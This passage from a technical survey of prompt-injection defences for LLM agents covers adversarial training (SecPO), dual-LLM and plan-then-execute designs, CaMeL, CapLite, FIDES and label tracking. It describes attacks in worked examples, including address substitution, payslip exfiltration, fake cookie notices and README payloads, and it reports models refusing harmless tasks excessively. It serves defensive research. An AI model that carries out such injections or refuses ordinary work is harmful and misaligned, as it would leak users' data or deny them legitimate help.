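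SecPO uses ordinary language models to search for attacks. For each training example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how closely each response follows the injection. The most successful injection goes into the next round, and after 30 rounds the search has tried 240 injections. With many searches running in parallel, training the small model Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors. Chen and colleagues then used the saved attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without a new search.

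The table shows attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B. SEP is a set of instruction-following tasks with an unrelated instruction in the data, and DTaP covers agent tasks in 12 settings. The adaptive attack, Genetic, evolves its wording over up to 800 attempts per task and was not used in training.

| Test | Undefended | SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 81.3% | 8.8% |
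| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, adaptive attack | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| DTaP, strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 7.6% |

Testing with fixed attacks alone would have missed most of the improvement. Meta-SecAlign also reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack to 2.2%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 78.8% of cases. On SEP, adding SecPO's stronger training attacks to Meta-SecAlign lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding SecPO's new loss as well lowered it to 13.3%.

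Training did not measurably reduce the model's utility. The model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training. On AgentDyn, which tests whether an agent can change its plan based on what it reads, it completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after training. In one AgentDyn task, the user wanted replacement shoes if the pair bought that day had a rating below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2 in a tool result and correctly bought another pair.

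Other results support the claim that one trained model can cover many entry points. In the 123 DTaP cases where at least two tools returned a payload, attacks succeeded 63 times against the undefended model and 4 times after SecPO training. The training examples contained only text, but the success rate of adaptive attacks written into images also fell, from at least 80% to zero.

In the adaptive AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded in seven of only 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The agent also used an AgentDojo option that repeats the user's request, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the training alone. Chen and colleagues also switched off Qwen's reasoning. When they applied the SecOPD recipe, which trains reasoning models, using their saved attacks instead of SecOPD's original data reduced attack success on DTaP from 48.4% to 15.5%,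 about twice SecPO's rate.

Most attacks that still worked presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the attacker claimed in a project's README file that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra program with weak cryptography. The agent did so and also completed the repair the user had requested. The courier could similarly write that the parcel cannot be released until the assistant forwards the payroll message.

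### What current frontier models score

Developers who use a closed model cannot run this training themselves, so they depend on the supplier's training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacker model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The company trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two internal scores from September. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's or the system's instructions. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, the kind relevant to the courier's email, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones, according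 to OpenAI's October update.

VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. Anthropic tested the model in four settings, including a browser agent, against an attacker that rewrites its attacks. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these results do not describe its current best.

| Model and source | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Indirect, from GPT-Red | 99.79% resisted |
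| GPT-6 Sol (鲍) | Indirect, from GPT-Red | 97.13% resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards (OpenAI) | Gray Swan's collected attacks, 15 attempts | At least one success in 8.5% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards (VentureBeat) | Adaptive, browser agent | 31.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards (VentureBeat) | Adaptive, browser agent | 0.5% of attempts succeeded |

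These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the attackers, settings and units all differ. The GPT-Red scores are averages over single queries, while the score from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Converting one to the other doesn't make them comparable. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77% per query would give about a 44% chance of at least one success in 15, and Astra's 0.21% would give about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks instead produced scores of 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, so Sol did better than its GPT-Red score suggests and Astra did worse. This is possibly because OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, so Astra may be better prepared for its attacks than for other people's.

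Similar scores from the same company can measure different things. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's old test of known attacks through connected services, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.23% against GPT-Red. OpenAI has since retired the old test because recent models were scoring close to the maximum.

An injection score also doesn't measure how much ordinary work the model refuses. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's 60 harmless tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attributed much of the shortfall to excessive refusals.

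Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratories. The software developer Simon Willison describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. The agent's prompt also contained explicit rules against obeying emails, so training may not be the only reason the attempts failed. Willison concludes that the laboratories' training makes attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

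### Whether a model can separate instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues have questioned whether language models can separate instructions from data at all. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes a common diagnosis that models have no mechanism for telling the two apart. A database can keep a command and its data in different fields, whereas a model's prompt is a single sequence in which writing style can outweigh the role markers. If the diagnosis is right, training can teach a model to recognise many attacks without giving it a way to separate instructions from data that works against all of them. *ASIDE* (2025) therefore tries to build the separation into the model's architecture.

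Chen and colleagues reply that a model alone can be very robust, and their SEP results are the most direct evidence. Each SEP task puts an unrelated instruction in the data and checks whether the model carries it out. Under fixed attacks, the undefended Qwen model did so in nearly every case and the trained one in 1.8% of cases. Training can therefore produce most of the separation between instructions and data in practice, but it doesn't guarantee it. The adaptive attack still succeeded in 13.3% of SEP cases, and Chen and colleagues expect stronger attacks and recommend other layers of defence.

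Their result also depends on the harness marking which text the model should distrust. They put all untrusted text in the input role in the DTaP tests, and they exclude cases where the agent has to work out whom to trust. Training removes the need for a detector at each entry point, but the text arriving there must still be labeled correctly. They give an email from someone the user knows as an example of trusted input. Trusting such emails would be risky for the mailbox assistant, because Greshake and colleagues had already shown an email attack that spread through the user's contacts.

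It is also unsettled how the model should treat a correctly labelled instruction. SecPO trains the model to disregard injected instructions, but some tasks require it to work with instructions as data, such as summarising an email that consists of requests. Other tasks require it to act on an instruction in the data if the user's request covers it. For example, the user may ask the assistant to answer a colleague's meeting request, and the colleague's email may say "please include the room number". Chen and colleagues think existing methods of preparing training data could help with the summarising tasks, but they regard reliably following only the authorised instructions as an open problem.

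## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

With filtering or training, the planner, the model that decides which tool calls to make, still reads text that an attacker may have written. Some rewritten payloads still worked after SecPO's training. Developers can instead build the agent so that the planner never sees a tool return. The courier's instruction then cannot make the planner call another tool, however it is worded. Nobody has to recognise the attack, so a new kind of payload is no more dangerous than a familiar one. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that security needs this kind of guarantee, because attackers will search for the 1% of attacks that a 99% accurate detector misses.

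An ordinary agent chooses each action from its whole history, including any untrusted text. Under strict separation, as Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, define it, the planner chooses only from the trusted text $T$ and the record $I_t$ of its own reasoning and actions up to step $t$. The empty set stands where the untrusted text would be:

$$A_t = \pi_p(T, \varnothing, I_t).$$

The planner's record must also be free of untrusted text, or the payload would come back in through $I_t$.

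### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the task and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as emails, and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. The controller runs the tools, stores their results in variables, and passes only the variables' names to the privileged model.

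Willison's example is an assistant that summarises one email. The mailbox assistant also has to answer a meeting request, so its run would be longer:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the mailbox tool and names the result `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the three emails and reports that `$VAR1` is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
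4. The privileged model asks for the calendar, which the controller stores as `$VAR3`.
5. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address of the person who wants to meet (`$VAR4`) and to write a reply using the emails and the calendar (`$VAR5`).
6. The privileged model calls the sending tool with `$VAR4` as the recipient and `$VAR5` as the text. The controller fills in the values and sends the email.
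7. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The quarantined model reads the courier's line in step 3 and may try to follow it, but it cannot send anything. Its answers stay untrusted no matter how many more prompts they pass through, because a hijacked model can copy the injected instruction into its output.

As an exception, Willison lets the quarantined model answer from a fixed set of categories if the controller checks the answer before passing it to the privileged model. For instance, the privileged model could have the quarantined model check whether any email contains a meeting request, and receive only "yes" or "no". A malicious email might cause a wrong answer but could not pass an instruction to the privileged model.

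He still called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The pattern also treats everything the user types as trusted, including any malicious text the user has pasted in.

Users can be deceived too, because they read what the quarantined model writes. In one of Willison's examples, an injected instruction makes the model encode private data and tell the user to paste the result into a website to get a picture of a monkey. Links and images can also carry private data in their addresses, so he would let the assistant show only those that point to approved sites.

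### Six patterns and what they forbid

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do.

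| Pattern | How it works | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates the user's request into one of a set of predefined actions | Reading what the action returns |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content | Adding or changing calls afterwards |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Harmful tool calls by the models that read, and free text from them to a model with tools |
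| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted content only through variable names | Reading that content with the privileged model, or calling tools with the quarantined one |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Departing from the program once it is running |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then deletes the request from the prompt | Using the user's original wording when writing the answer |

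Context minimisation addresses attacks in the user turn, while the other five mainly restrict what outside data can do.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant commits to two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, with the email's text to be filled in later. A payload in a calendar entry can change that text but cannot add a third call or change the recipient.

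They expect that keeping untrusted text away from the planning model will limit an email assistant very little, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what the emails contain. Some requests do need a flexible plan, such as telling the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, because the assistant doesn't know in advance whom to email or how many emails to send.

Planning in advance is harder when the agent has to react to what it finds. Hu and colleagues point out that a programming agent reads error messages and revises its approach. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write out responses to every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches,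 compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

Some designs let a little untrusted text through to reduce this problem. In *Twin Agent*, a model that reads everything sends short hints to the model that acts. Hu and colleagues assume that short injections rarely work on the strongest models, and they also run a detector on each hint. The planner's safety again depends on how well it resists injected instructions.

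Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a programming agent, which would see outside documentation only as a formal list of functions with names of at most 30 characters. In a blog post, Willison (2025) doubts that this is safe. His example is the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which is within the limit at 29 characters and refers to a command that deletes files.

Google's Chrome browser lets its planner read web pages but isolates a separate critic model, which sees only metadata about each proposed action and can veto it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the dual-LLM pattern partly inspired the design.

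### What the attacker can still choose

In step 5 of the mailbox run, the quarantined model supplies the recipient's address. The courier could write the notice so that this model returns the attacker's address instead of the colleague's. The privileged model would still call the right tool at the right time, but the controller would send the reply to the attacker. The quarantined model has also read the payslip, so if hijacked, it could put the salary details in the reply.

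The paper on CaMeL, a later system that tracks where each value came from, described this flaw, and Willison then acknowledged it. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can replace the address.

Foerster and colleagues distinguish two properties. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. The dual-LLM pattern guarantees only control flow integrity. Foerster and colleagues exploited this gap by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on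 the fake one and opened the attacker's website.

*PlanGuard* (2026) calls the two kinds of attack function hijacking and argument hijacking. In its example of argument hijacking, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder and the payload makes it delete a system directory instead. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need an instruction. An invoice that lists the wrong account, like the false doctor's address that gets past tool-result parsing, contains no command for a trained model to ignore. Checking the names and order of the tool calls wouldn't help either, because an expected payment can still go to an unauthorised account (*The Devil is in the Context*, 2026).

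A map-reduce design, in which a fresh quarantined model reads each email separately, would limit the damage. The model reading the courier's email would never see the payslip, so the line in that email could not make it copy the payslip into its answer. The courier could still lie about anything the agent takes from that email, and some tasks require one model to compare several messages.

### How CapLite ties arguments to the request

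*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026), a system for agents that run on small language models, closes much of this gap. Ordinary code enforces its rule that every argument that decides whom or what an action affects must appear in the user's request.

CapLite's code first sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. Tools that "get" or "search" are classed as read-only, and tools that "send" or "pay" are classed as write tools, which change something. CapLite does not run any tool it cannot classify. The code then sorts the write tools' arguments. Recipients, amounts, accounts and similar arguments are authority fields, whereas message text, dates and simple options are not. A web address is an authority field even for a read-only tool, because fetching an attacker's address can leak data.

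A run has five stages:

1. The Planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It lists up to ten calls, copying arguments from the request or leaving placeholders. From then on, no part of the system can add, remove or reorder write calls.
2. The Reader makes up to ten read-only calls and can change its searches as it learns more.
3. The Binder fills each placeholder by choosing from values that code has extracted from the tool returns. For an authority field, the code offers only values that also appear in the request. A Composer writes free text, such as the body of an email.
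4. The Mediator, which is also code, checks each write call before it runs. Authority arguments must match the request exactly, so a request that mentions 100 does not permit a payment of 1.
5. The Reporter writes the answer to the user.

The model's mistakes can make the agent drop an action or pick the wrong value from the request, but they cannot weaken two guarantees. The write calls that run are always the first few in the Planner's list, in the same order. Every authority argument $a$ in those calls also satisfies

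$$a \in \mathcal{G}(q) \cup C,$$

where $\mathcal{G}(q)$ is the set of values stated in the request $q$ and $C$ is the set of values the user has confirmed during the run.

For the mailbox assistant, the Planner would commit to one email with a placeholder for the recipient. Forwarding the payslip would require a second email, which the Mediator would block. The user never gave the colleague's address, so CapLite would also stop and ask the user about the recipient. This check would catch a false address only if the user noticed it.

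Xu and colleagues considered a looser, more convenient rule that would accept a record found during the task if its description matched a phrase in the request. Because a matching description doesn't show who created the record, an attacker can create one that matches, such as a shared file with the name the user mentioned. The attack succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts under the looser rule and in none of 104 under the exact one.

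CapLite does not restrict the text of a message or the final answer, and an injection can also change dates and times. So the courier's line could still make the summary misleading or change the wording of the reply.

### What CapLite blocks and what it costs

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. They compared it with four defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules that code enforces. The model writes a policy of permitted calls in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, an expected sequence with constraints in DRIFT, and a program in CaMeL. The table shows results under AgentDojo's fixed "important message" attack, averaged over the models.

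| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite's guarantees do not depend on how an attacker words the payload, so the zero is stronger evidence than it would be if it came only from fixed attacks. Two attacks that Xu and colleagues designed against CapLite also failed. The count leaves out one AgentDojo goal that CapLite does not defend against, which is to make the agent include a sentence in its final answer.

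Larger models did not make the other defences safer. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 6.8% of the time with the smallest model and 29.9% with the largest. With Progent, the success rate rose from 3.0% to 14.2%, because the larger models were more likely to follow injections and the policies they wrote did not make up for this.

CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. In about 43% of its failures without an attack, the Planner had chosen the wrong write calls or left out a necessary one. Another 8% came from requests for confirmation, which nobody answered in the experiment. Even if all those runs had succeeded, utility would have risen by only about six percentage points. Most of the loss therefore came from asking small models to plan before they had seen any data, and these results don't show how much utility a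 stronger planner would lose.

Xu and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using eight of the models and 7,432 attacks:

| Version | Successful attacks | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CapLite | 0 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Planner may add write calls after reading | 53 | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| No Mediator | 106 | 31.2% | 29.6% |

The 53 attacks succeeded even though the Mediator was still checking every argument. A planner that can add actions after reading is open to any attack whose goal uses only values from the request. For example, if the user had given the colleague's address, the courier could have made the agent send the payslip to that colleague. Fixing the write calls in advance prevented all 53 attacks and reduced utility under attack by less than one point on average. The effect on utility varied between models, though, and Gemma-4-E4B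 completed 33.0% of ordinary tasks when it could add write calls and 24.7% when it could not.

The exact-match rule limited the agent more, because the right value is often in an email or a file instead of the request. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the rule by also accepting values from the user's own protected records and from senders whom the user named and the platform has authenticated. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, an argument can come from a message that Alice sent, but not from one that someone else sent in her name.

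ROPE also lets the agent change its plan during the task. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time across four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. ROPE's security depends on the system correctly recording where each piece of text came from.

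## The case for tracking where data came from

CapLite accepts a recipient only if the user stated or confirmed it, so it has to stop whenever the right address is in an email or a file. Software that records the origin of each value can be more selective. In the mailbox example, the colleague's address and the attacker's address both arrive by email, but from different senders. The payslip comes from a message meant only for the user and the payroll office. If each value has a label that records its origin or who may receive it, ordinary code can compare the labels before a tool call runs.

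The strongest argument for labels is that a harmful call usually combines two things that are harmless separately. Either untrusted data reaches a powerful tool, such as an attacker's account number in a payment, or private data reaches an outside recipient. The mailbox assistant has good reason to read the payslip and to send email, so a rule about either action alone would not help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts access control, which only decides whether an agent may use a tool, with information-flow control, which follows data over a long range. The payslip might pass through a summary, a translation and a draft reply before it reaches the sending tool. As long as the software copies the label at every step, a check at the last step works as well as one at the first, regardless of how the payload is worded.

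Labels can also stop harmful calls that no attacker caused, such as those made by mistake. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an injection can make an agent do anything a user's prompt could make it do.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the dual-LLM pattern's privileged and quarantined models but adds a way to trace data between them. As Willison described it in April 2025, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter runs one operation at a time. When the program needs information from untrusted text, such as an email address, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.

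The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value. These are permission data that record where the value came from and where it may go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, Sources and Readers. For example, a calendar event might be readable only by the user and the people invited, and its description might count as trusted only if the user wrote it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that receives the arguments and their capabilities. The function either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. A policy for changing a password might require the new password to come from a trusted source, while a policy for reading the latest email might always allow the call.

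### Sending Bob the document

In the CaMeL paper's example of the dual-LLM pattern's flaw, the user wants to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both its name and Bob's address. CaMeL's privileged model could turn the request into a program like this:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
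document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, an agent built on the dual-LLM pattern would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL would stop at the last line of the program. Its interpreter has recorded that `address` came from the notes, so the policy for `send_email` can refuse the call or ask the user to approve the recipient.

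A policy can also check whether the recipient is one of the document's permitted readers. If Bob already has access to the document, the agent can send him the legitimate email without asking for confirmation, while an email to the attacker's address fails the check.

However, knowing where a value came from isn't enough to tell whether it is correct. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so a rule based only on the recipient's source would interrupt legitimate emails too, and the user would have to spot the false address. The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's name. If Bob is allowed to read the substituted document, a check on who may read it won't stop it from being sent.

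CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. The company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but none of the tool returns. The quarantined model does a simpler task, so it could be a smaller model running on the user's own computer.

### Checking the whole plan and several agents

*The Devil is in the Context* tested defences on newly generated attack cases. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, the lowest rate of the defences tested, and 17.5% of the time without a defence. Later work has looked for weaknesses in what CaMeL's policies can express and where its labels can get lost.

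CaMeL checks one call at a time while the program runs. The agent may therefore do a lot of work before it reaches a call that the policy refuses. Such policies also can't easily require something to happen later, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens. CaMeLoT checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which represents each point in the program and the possible moves between them. A model checker then searches every path for violations of rules such as

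$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_direct\_message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted}).$$

$\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point", so under the rule the agent must never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. In one example, a three-line program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address and sends him a message. The program breaks the rule because the address came from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT shows the failing path to the privileged model, which can then revise its plan.

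This early check cannot replace the later one. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system from three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a user's request. The notification agent's privileged model read the injected instruction and wrote a program that would also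 send an email.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent the instruction and the data separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool return, and the data keeps its capabilities as it moves. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all data policies for these tests, so the figures measure how well the systems protected the choice of tool calls, not whether they would have caught a false address.

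### How FIDES combines labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. The planner still chooses one call at a time, and software labels every message, tool call, argument and tool return.

Each label has two parts. The integrity part is $\mathrm{T}$ for trusted or $\mathrm{U}$ for untrusted. The confidentiality part can be simply public or secret, but a more precise version lists the people who may read the data. When the agent derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new label is the join of the old ones:

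$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

The join is the least restrictive label that respects the restrictions of both. If $i$ is the integrity part and $R$ the set of permitted readers, this means

$$(i_x, R_x) \sqcup (i_y, R_y) = (i_x \sqcup i_y,\; R_x \cap R_y), \qquad \mathrm{T} \sqcup \mathrm{U} = \mathrm{U}.$$

Suppose the mail server has confirmed that the payslip came from the payroll office, so the system trusts it. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, which gives the payslip two readers, the user and the payroll office. The courier's notice is untrusted, and its readers are the user and the courier. A summary of both emails gets the label

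$$(\mathrm{T}, \{\text{user}, \text{payroll}\}) \sqcup (\mathrm{U}, \{\text{user}, \text{courier}\}) = (\mathrm{U}, \{\text{user}\}).$$

The summary is untrusted because the courier could have influenced it. Only the user may read it, because the courier has no right to see the payslip and the payroll office has no right to see the delivery notice.

FIDES uses these labels in two policies. The first allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context, and can also require trusted arguments. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is in the set of permitted readers $R$. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the first policy to consequential actions, but lets a tool that sends data out satisfy either policy. If the planner reads the courier's line and tries to forward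 the payslip, the call fails both policies because the decision came from an untrusted context and the outside address is not among the payslip's permitted readers.

The second policy limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent one by itself. For instance, the courier could still make the agent send the payslip back to the payroll office, but the payslip would reach only someone already entitled to read it.

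### Keeping the planner's context trusted

An ordinary planner that reads all three emails ends up with an untrusted context, and only the user is allowed to read anything it writes. Its reply to the colleague would then fail both policies, even if none of the emails contained an attack.

FIDES avoids this by comparing the label of each field in a tool return with the label of the planner's context. If showing a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see trusted fields, such as a timestamp the mail system generated. When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES inserts the stored value with its original label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the message body.

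The planner can have a quarantined model summarise the emails into another variable or answer a yes-or-no question about them, as in the dual-LLM pattern. FIDES can also label the answer with the form it is allowed to take. A policy can then let the planner act on one untrusted bit but not on untrusted free text.

FIDES allows more flexible planning than CaMeL. A CaMeL program fixes all its possible branches before any tool returns data, whereas a FIDES planner can read a variable's contents partway through a task and change its plan. Reading them makes the context untrusted, which restricts later tool calls.

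Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policy checks. It succeeded 21 times against an agent with FIDES's variables but no policy checks, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instruction inside. With policy checks, the researchers counted no successes. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, but the researchers excluded cases where the policy had blocked the call or allowed the action, or where only text had changed.

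Policy checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the policies provided the security, while the variables allowed more tasks to continue. FIDES had unusually good labels in this test because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. Developers of a real system would not have a list of the fields attackers would target.

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one value to another, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant emails a lender the word "yes" only if the salary on the payslip exceeds a certain amount. The email contains nothing copied from the payslip, but it reveals that the salary is above that amount. *SPA* covers this case by giving every step inside a branch the label of the condition that led to it. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee against such leaks too restrictive,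 because it would rule out most publicly visible actions after the agent reads any private data.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework, where labels pass through tool calls automatically.

### When one untrusted read restricts everything

Because joining labels can only add restrictions, an agent that reads widely may become unable to do much. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a label blocks a call in its system, further reading cannot unblock it. An assistant that opens one untrusted web page early in a long task may be blocked from updating a database an hour later, even if the page had nothing to do with the update.

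The software can't tell which parts of the prompt the model used in a given call, so it normally gives the output the labels of all of them. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in open-source programs and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Any label the output takes from those inputs restricts it unnecessarily.

APPA's main remedy is to have a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted content. The parent agent first fixes the form of the answer, for example a ticket number, a severity level from a list and the name of a component. The copy starts with the parent's label, reads the web page and returns only those fields. The system then discards the copy, so the page's text never reaches the parent. APPA excludes free text from these answers, but a hijacked copy could still report a minor fault as critical, so developers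 have to decide explicitly whether to treat the returned values as trusted. If an agent needs an exception, APPA can let a person or an automated rule approve that exact call without relaxing the restrictions on later ones.

In APPA's tests on simulated office workflows, removing the temporary copies cut the share of tasks one model completed from about 88% to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either version.

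The user can also vouch for data once, which security researchers call endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten without further approval, whereas a planner that opened it without endorsement would need approval for each. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo with the o4-mini model, this reduced human approvals across completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2.

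Endorsement shifts the risk to a single decision by the user. If the user skimmed the courier's notice and endorsed it, the payload would become trusted along with the tracking number. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject harmful requests, and they leave to future work the design of prompts that would help people do so. They also do not offer a similar one-time release of private data, because whether the data is safe to share depends heavily on the recipient and the situation.

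Sightline instead tries to drop the labels a model's output doesn't need. It measures the model's attention to each input during generation, and a trained classifier estimates which inputs influenced the output. Sightline sets the classifier's threshold using annotated examples, so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real influences on average. With that share set to 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels in a sample of 120 AgentDojo steps, and a policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls.

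This makes part of the protection statistical again. If Sightline misses a real influence, the label disappears and the later policy check has nothing to act on. Its limit on missed influences also relies on new calls resembling the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker could break that condition by designing text to defeat the classifier, which the AgentDojo attacks were not designed to do.

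Another unsolved question in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is how much data each label should cover. One label for a whole mailbox restricts too much, but separate labels for every sentence would be lost when a model combines the sentences into a summary.

### Putting CaMeL into practice

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, examine what a company would have to change before using CaMeL. They first object that CaMeL, like the dual-LLM pattern, trusts whatever the user pastes in. They propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases that try to override instructions. They would also label anything taken from an uploaded file so it could not trigger an irreversible action without special permission.

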